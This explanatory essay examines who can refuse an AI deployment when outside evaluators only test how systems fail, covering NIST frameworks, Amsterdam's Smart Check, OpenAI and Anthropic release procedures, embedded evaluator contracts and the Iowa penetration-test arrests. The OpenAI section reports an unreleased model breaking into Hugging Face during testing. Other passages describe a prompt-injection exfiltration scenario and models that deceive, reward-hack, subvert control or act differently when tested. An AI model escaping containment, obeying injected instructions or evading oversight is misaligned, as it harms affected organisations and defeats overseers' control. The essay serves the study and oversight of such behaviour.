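# Who decides whether an AI system should be deployed when outside evaluators only test how it fails

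## What testing an AI system leaves undecided

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The name comes from war games. In a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, red pieces stood for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from that game through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI. AI developers now bring in outside specialists for this work. OpenAI has done so for its most advanced models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

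The people who test an AI system seldom decide whether to release it or use it for a particular job. That decision usually belongs to the developer or the organisation that will run the system. This raises the question of who should be able to refuse a deployment, and on what grounds.

### Terms

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how well it works and what harm it might cause, before or after people start using it. Red teaming is one kind of evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. An audit is a formal review of whether a system or an organisation meets a stated standard, whereas red teaming can be done without such a standard.

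People often use "red teaming" loosely for the whole process of testing an AI system. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University objected to this usage in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* because red teaming is only one phase of that process.

An outside evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a system or reviews the developer's safety claims. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, by releasing a model or applying it to a particular task. A use case is a task done for particular people in a particular setting. The release decision, which engineers also call "go/no-go", is the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or cancel.

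### Three questions

Whoever decides whether to deploy an AI system has to determine how it can fail or how people can abuse it, whether the risk that remains after repairs is acceptable, and whether anyone should use AI for this purpose at all.

A red team is normally asked only how the system can fail. The designers of the exercise set the scope of the test beforehand by writing a threat model, which describes the system, the weaknesses of interest and the situations in which they might matter. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about a swindler who talks an employee into opening the door, it provides personnel files. Either team will learn something about the vault, but neither has any reason to ask whether the bank should be holding those valuables.

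The choice of target also affects what it means when a test finds no problems. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, point out that a system may look free of discrimination because nobody told the red team to look for it. They warn that red teaming with vague aims could become a rubber stamp for companies' products. Written rules of engagement, which set the terms of a security test, can make its limits clear but do not remove them.

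Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable means comparing a measurement with a limit. Testers can supply the measurement, but the organisation sets the limit. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of a voluntary framework now under revision, separates the two. Under "Map", an organisation works out a system's purpose and setting and records how much risk it will tolerate. Under "Measure", it tests the system and checks that the residual risk does not exceed that tolerance. The organisation's executive leadership is responsible for decisions about the risks of deployment. NIST's *Manage*, part of the companion guidance, defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks and lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. A tester can inform that choice, but technical skill does not give them the authority to accept a risk on behalf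 of other people.

Organisations can ask whether a use of AI should exist before there is anything to test. NIST expects the mapping work to support an initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop or deploy a system. It also says that AI may be the wrong solution to a given problem and that organisations should consider workable alternatives without AI. But the framework is less definite about who decides this than it is about risk. NIST calls deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool "the joint responsibility of all AI actors", which gives no particular person the power to refuse.

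Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to advise on more than how a system fails. They argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models. They would start at what they call inception, with the red team asking whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. This would widen the advice but would not by itself let the red team decide on deployment, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations need not act on every risk a red team identifies. *Reality Check* (2025) likewise says that red teaming can "inform" go/no-go decisions by establishing the conditions under which a system stops working safely.

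### A worked example

A hypothetical benefits office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 are committing fraud. The office has built a tool that gives each claimant a risk score and flags those with the highest scores for investigation. When nobody tries to fool it, the tool flags 1,600 of the fraudsters and misses the other 400, who look like honest claimants in the data. It also flags 5% of the 98,000 honest claimants, or 4,900 people.

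Before launch, the office hires a red team to find out whether fraudsters could evade the tool. The team finds that claimants can lower their scores by leaving one optional box on the claim form blank, and that half of the 1,600 detectable fraudsters would escape if they all learned this trick. The office makes the box compulsory, and the team confirms that the trick no longer works. Suppose the change doesn't affect honest claimants' scores.

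| | With the trick in use | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Fraudsters missed | 1,200 | 400 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| All flags | 5,700 | 6,500 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 86% | 75% |

The test succeeded on its own terms. The team found a real weakness, the office repaired it, and the number of correct flags doubled. About three flags in four still point at honest people. The reason lies in the proportions of the two groups:

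share of flags that are correct = (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.25

Here 0.80 is the fraction of fraudsters the tool catches, 0.02 is the fraction of claimants who commit fraud, and 0.05 is the fraction of honest claimants it flags by mistake. The red team's work raised the catch rate from 0.40 to 0.80. If further work raised it to 1.00, 71% of flags would still be wrong, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1. To bring wrong flags down to half of the total with the catch rate at 0.80, the office would have to cut its error rate among honest claimants from 5% to about 1.6%, and closing loopholes doesn't lower that rate.

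None of this proves the office should abandon the tool. If the office picked 6,500 claimants at random, it would catch about 130 fraudsters, so the tool does roughly twelve times better than chance. The office could also have given the red team a wider brief. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* quotes a definition of red teaming from a 2023 US executive order that includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for. A team with that brief might well have reported the 4,900 wrong flags.

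Someone would still have to judge whether 4,900 wrong flags is too many. Given the same test results, an office that tolerates up to four wrong flags in five would approve the tool, and an office with a limit of two in three would reject it. An office that accepted this number might still ask whether it should be scoring people who have given no grounds for suspicion, or whether checking declared income against tax records would be enough.

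The figures are close to real ones. Benefit fraud in Britain is 2.2%, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), which does not specify whether that is a share of claims or of money. The minister also said that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick out claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Requiring staff to decide each case guards against some errors, but it does not settle whether a model should choose the cases.

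### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would score welfare applications on 15 characteristics and send the riskiest to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and that all three approved.

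The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's analysts first ran the model in May 2022, so the council had no test results when it objected. Its objection would have applied even to a model that passed every test.

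In the May tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality. The city's team adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. The repair was competent, but it did not address the council's complaint. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the project, and attributed its resistance to emotion about the benefits system and fear of another scandal. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the problems with using such a model on real people were fundamental and could not be fixed.

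From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that bias had returned in the opposite direction, with women and Dutch nationals now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Investigations mostly increased, and they found real problems at nearly the same rate as caseworkers had. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that political pressure had also been mounting.

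Test results can therefore help answer whether an AI system should be used at all. If a tool does no better than the staff it was meant to replace, there is much less reason to use it. Good results are weaker evidence that a system should be used. Even if Smart Check had been fair and accurate, it would still have been an algorithm for choosing which welfare applicants to investigate, which the council opposed.

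Researchers disagree about when predictive tools should be built or used to make decisions about people. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) treats the decision to build such a tool as partly a matter of validity, meaning whether the data and the prediction target capture what the decision is about. Careful analysis could settle some of that in advance. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) reports other scholars' more sweeping conclusion that using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them "should be considered presumptively illegitimate". Asked in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* whether governments should use algorithms for fraud detection if they cannot rule out discrimination, the researcher Hilde Weerts called it a difficult question and suggested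 that preventing fraud might be a better aim than detecting it.

### Releasing a model and approving a use

The benefits office and the city of Amsterdam were each deciding about one use, in a setting they knew. A company that releases a general-purpose model cannot list the tasks customers will use it for, so its testers tend to concentrate on dangers that would exist wherever the model is used, such as help with cyberattacks. If a benefits office later adopts the model to summarise claimants' files, the developer's red team will have tested it without knowing the office's claim form, fraud rate or appeals procedure.

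CSET compares two threat models that show how much an AI system's risks depend on its setting. In one, a language model works as a company's assistant with access to email and private data, and the concern is that it will obey instructions hidden in a message and send the data to an attacker. In the other, a language model answers questions from the public, and the concern is that it will give false legal advice that somebody acts on. The same underlying model could serve in both roles, but a buyer would learn little about the second from a good result in the first.

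NIST advises organisations to document and disclose the residual risks that they pass on to those who acquire or use their systems. The buyer then has to decide whether those risks are acceptable for its own purpose. A buyer that refuses stops only its own use, whereas a developer that withholds a model stops every use, including many that nobody would have objected to.

### Who could say no

Four parties could hold the power to refuse deployment. The first is a named official who accepts the residual risk and answers for the decision to operate the system, who might be the director in the invented benefits office. The second is the evaluator, whose contract could allow it to advise against the launch as well as list the faults. The third is an outside authority, such as a regulator, with power over both the office and its testers. The fourth is the public, acting through a legislature, a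 vote, or a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council if its objections were binding. These arrangements can be combined. For example, a law might forbid scoring claimants for fraud but let an official decide whether the same office may use AI to translate its letters.

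## Who approves releases at AI companies, and what outside evaluators may do

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own leaders hold the power to refuse a release. Outside evaluators give those leaders evidence and criticism, and since October 2026 some have worked inside the companies to gather that evidence. Their contracts cover what they may look at and what they may publish. As the parties have described them, none of these contracts lets an evaluator hold back a model.

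### OpenAI's procedure

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules for the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) published the second in May, it said the first remained the foundation of its approach.

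Before a deployment, OpenAI first runs evaluations that are easy to repeat on many models. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new risk tier. In cyber offence, for instance, a second-tier model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a third-tier model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI checks the scores against other evidence, such as red teaming by human experts and evaluations by third parties, and then makes what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

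The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of OpenAI, then reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Outside evaluators take part at OpenAI's invitation. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company "may" seek input from external experts, including opinions that help the Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed deployment. That group can only make recommendations. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it records its reasons and the conditions under which they might stop holding, with input from external experts "as available and appropriate".

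The frameworks contain rules against release. OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open up new ones. It does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the company decides what level is acceptable and when its safeguards are sufficient, so these rules depend heavily on the judgement of the people they are meant to restrain. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

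OpenAI can also change the rules. Its executives, general counsel and safety leaders are among those who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and its legal department runs the process. The company presents material changes to two boards for oversight and publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days of the update.

One of those boards belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments about who would control safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls safety the narrow domain where "total nonprofit control survived". If so, the Foundation could overrule the company's leaders on a release. But the campaign sees early warning signs that the Foundation is not exercising enough oversight. The other board, that of OpenAI Ireland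 Limited, oversees these risks for the purposes of EU law.

These procedures cover only a few kinds of harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The severe harms it addresses include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and the company expects monitoring after launch to help more than testing beforehand. If the benefits office in the earlier example built its tool on an OpenAI model, the wrongful flagging of 4,900 claimants would fall outside all four categories.

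### OpenAI's pause on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, after finding that it might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Around the same time, OpenAI was dealing with a security breach. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

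OpenAI also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Automated classifiers sample the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing load. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

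OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and devise attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated at this level, and the rating meant that it needed stronger safeguards.

The episode is evidence that a company's internal procedure can interrupt work on a valuable product. It is weaker evidence that the procedure binds the company, because OpenAI itself rated the model, imposed the pause and judged which safeguards would be enough, while it was rewriting the framework that governs those decisions. The breach also showed that release decisions cannot prevent harm a model causes before release, since OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face.

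Accounts differ on who inside OpenAI now does the testing. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, published the denial above the original story and noted that in both accounts, senior staff in different teams are responsible for different risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI said that its research leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The original story had warned that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. That is less of a worry if one executive receives all the results, but that executive's ability to resist pressure to launch then matters more.

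### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic's refusal in November 2026 was broader. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), though smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

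Anthropic made these decisions itself. A developer can evidently hold back its own products before anything has gone wrong, without an order from a regulator or an evaluator. But Anthropic also set the condition for ending the pause and will judge whether it has met that condition. A pause on general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally. Anthropic addressed internal use separately, with an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

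In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. So it would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share their evidence and conclusions. On this account, evaluators examine the company's reasoning on behalf of people who can't see it, and the company still makes the decisions.

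### Contracts before 2026

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave evaluators much less freedom to do that job. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with organisations that tested models before launch. One excerpt required testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing", and treated anything they produced using an unreleased model as confidential. A tester who found a serious problem before launch therefore needed OpenAI's written permission to tell the public.

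The terms of the agreement were also confidential. Unless OpenAI agreed, a tester could not explain the conditions under which it had worked, so readers of its report could not tell what OpenAI might have prevented it from including. Under another, somewhat looser excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, and did not cover noncommercial research on versions of the technology that were already public.

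OpenAI could veto publications by its outside testers, and said it reviewed them to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. Several testers did publish, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them. The veto's existence does not show that OpenAI used it to suppress unfavorable results. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

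The same document describes how OpenAI handled one set of outside recommendations. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI estimated how dangerous it could become if somebody retrained it to cause harm. It asked outside assessors to review the method, and they sent recommendations over several weeks. OpenAI chose which ones to follow and changed parts of the final process in response. It recorded the suggestions it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

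Government bodies have tested OpenAI's models too, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both originally called "AI safety institutes". In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the two institutes and with private organisations "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". For the reasoning model o3, it gave third-party assessors early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI describes the government institutes much as it describes the private testers, as a check on its findings, and does not say that they have to approve the launch.

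### Why evaluators moved inside

The Hugging Face breach strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators earlier access to models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators had often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release.

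Apollo Research gave three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do damage there, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An outsider who only questions a finished model will learn little about the first two problems and may be misled by the third.

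Apollo Research concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It had an interest in that conclusion, since it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. But the breach supports at least part of its argument, because nobody could have learned from the finished product that OpenAI had left an earlier model unmonitored.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Security researchers often give software companies this time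 because attackers can use an unrepaired flaw. But when an AI model is awaiting release, delaying publication can also mean that the model launches before the findings are public.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. By then, both companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation.

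### The agreements compared

The four organisations at OpenAI have different jobs. Apollo Research and METR look for misbehaviour by models, while Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews the tests that OpenAI uses to detect it. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes information. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each job in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

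| Agreement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-launch testing contracts, 2025 | Particular capabilities and risks | Early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards | Only with OpenAI's written approval |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs | Own report, on released models only, with redactions |
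| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Whether models try to subvert human control | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from that run | Own findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, 2026 | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
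| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access for six people | Own reports, with redactions but no company veto |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities and choose which experiments to try within the run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour.

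Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. OpenAI said Goodfire's work would be primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who would use the findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may be a good way to improve a model, but it gives the public less of a check on the company.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research will publish one report on training and another on the other three questions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a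 removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule could stop an evaluator from publishing an employee's mistaken impression as fact. But if an employee warns about something that left no written trace, the public might never learn of it unless OpenAI chooses to confirm it.

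### Transluce's terms, step by step

The most complete public account of an embedded contract is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from 13 November 2026.

Before the work starts, OpenAI reviews and approves the people Transluce wants to send. It can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and temporary workspace.

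The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They get privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe.

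They can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests, since a long list of refusals would look bad. But Transluce can only ask for material that it knows or suspects exists.

Disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly.

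At the end, Transluce writes a report and has editorial control over it. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings.

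Sending the full report to the committee bypasses the managers whose work the evaluators might criticise. The committee could weigh evidence that the public version leaves out. The benefit depends on what the committee does with the report, and the agreement between Transluce and OpenAI does not commit the committee to any particular response.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 and to have broader and deeper access for it, but they have not settled the details.

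### What Anthropic can remove

Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further than OpenAI's pilots in one respect. Six METR staff can use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

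METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, illustrates how much a company can withhold without a veto. The nonprofit studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

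METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't retrace much of the reasoning behind them. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different view, and nobody outside the two organisations can easily find out. The report still raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which also noted that some people in the field were calling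 for new regulation.

Secrecy was less of an obstacle in an earlier, more limited exercise. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit METR checked part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. METR read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's review contained no specific redactions at Anthropic's request. When an evaluator sees more, a larger share of its evidence is likely to be confidential, although two reports are too few to establish a pattern.

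### What Altman promised and what OpenAI offered

Critics compared OpenAI's pilots with what Altman had said in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx found it hard to imagine an employee who had no Slack access and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

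Apollo Research's arrangements support part of this complaint. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to the evaluators. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to raise a concern quietly would probably hesitate. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

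OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

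Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because they were voluntary and the partners were credible, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its pledges under the White House accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz feared that the company was retreating from the stronger commitment, but hoped that the pilots would lead to it.

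The critics are right that OpenAI has so far not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI's reply is mostly about what it may offer later, and the larger assessment planned with Transluce for 2027 will be an early test of that. The pilots still have some value. Under the contracts that OpenAI published a year earlier, an evaluator could not disclose its terms without permission. Transluce and Apollo Research have now published their terms, so critics can compare the pilots with Altman's promise.

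### If an evaluator wanted to delay a release

Suppose that in the third week of its pilot, Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of deception in an internal model that OpenAI plans to launch two weeks later. The terms of the contract make it fairly clear what Transluce could do.

The evaluator could tell OpenAI what it had found and advise against the launch. It could also ask for more access to investigate. If OpenAI refused, the evaluator could take the dispute to the company's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee. It could not publish the result, because the model would still be internal-only. The six weeks would end a week after the launch, and OpenAI would have the right to see the report before the public did. Even if the launch lifted the ban on publishing results about that model, a published warning would come too late to affect the decision.

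The published terms would not require OpenAI to delay the launch until Transluce finished its work, or to respond publicly to its advice. Apollo Research would be in a similar position. Its protection against redactions made because findings are unfavourable would help it publish criticism, but would not give it time to do so before a release. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, which makes public opposition easier, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model.

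In the Transluce example, the Safety and Security Committee would have the best chance of stopping the launch, because it is part of the board of the nonprofit that kept control over safety decisions. Transluce would have to reach the committee within two weeks, and the committee would have to be willing to overrule the company's leaders based on what an outside evaluator told it.

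## The view that testers should report and officials decide

Transluce cannot block a launch, and a professional security tester would expect that. Organisations often hire people to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses they find. Someone with authority over the system then decides whether it should run. On this view, testers should stay out of that decision, even if they understand the system's faults better than anyone else.

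### What rules of engagement contain

In a penetration test, testers break into a system using the methods of real attackers. Without permission, much of this would violate the organisation's policies, and some of it could be a crime. The testers and the organisation therefore agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints" established before a security test starts. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* includes a template for these rules (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008).

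The rules permit testers to do things that the organisation usually forbids. The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management should sign them. If another company houses part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too. For tests that involve entering buildings, Scarfone and colleagues recommend a signed form with contact details that testers can show police or security guards.

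The rules also protect systems that people are using, since a test can crash a server or expose private records. An organisation might forbid testers to touch its payroll database, or restrict testing to the evening. It can record the internet addresses of the testers' machines so that its staff can tell the test from a real attack. The rules should also cover when testers should stop, for example if they come across a real intruder, and who can let them resume.

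Finally, the rules limit what testers are asked to do. They list the targets and the permitted and prohibited methods, and testers normally need written permission to depart from them. Afterwards the testers report weaknesses and recommend repairs, which the system's owner or manager should approve before anyone carries them out. The template has sections on scope, logistics, targets and reporting, among others, but none on whether the organisation should be running the system, and the organisation keeps the authority to operate it.

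### The arrests in Iowa

Early on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a company that the state's court administration had hired to test its security. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that the men waited for the police and showed deputies a letter listing state employees who could vouch for them. The deputies made some calls and seemed satisfied. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived, and the men spent nearly 24 hours in custody on burglary charges.

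Under their contract, the men could pose as staff and enter restricted areas, but they could not force doors open or subvert alarms. They said they had found a door unlocked, let it lock, and then opened the latch with a plastic cutting board. Leonard thought this broke the rule about forcing doors. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied.

The court administration said it had hired Coalfire to test the security of electronic records, not "forced entry into a building". But the contract seemed to include plans to break into courthouses, as the Associated Press (2019) noted. Reports by the Associated Press and KrebsOnSecurity describe problems at several points where NIST's guide recommends a precaution:

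| Precaution in NIST's guide | What happened in Iowa |
|---|---|
| Senior management signs the rules | The courts' information technology staff entered into the contract |
| Other owners consent in writing | Coalfire did not realise that the county owned some of what it was testing |
| The rules set the hours of the test | Court officials said they had not expected a test outside business hours |
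| The plan covers any need to inform the police | The client did not want Coalfire to tell local police, and state officials did not tell them either |
| Testers carry a form with contacts | One contact did not answer, and another did not believe the men had permission to break in |

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, thought that everyone involved had meant well but that people might have made decisions they had no authority to make. Iowa's chief justice had changed the courts' rules in October 2019. According to the radio station KIOS, he banned physical break-ins and entry outside business hours in security tests. He also required a lawyer to review security contracts and the court administrator to approve each one personally.

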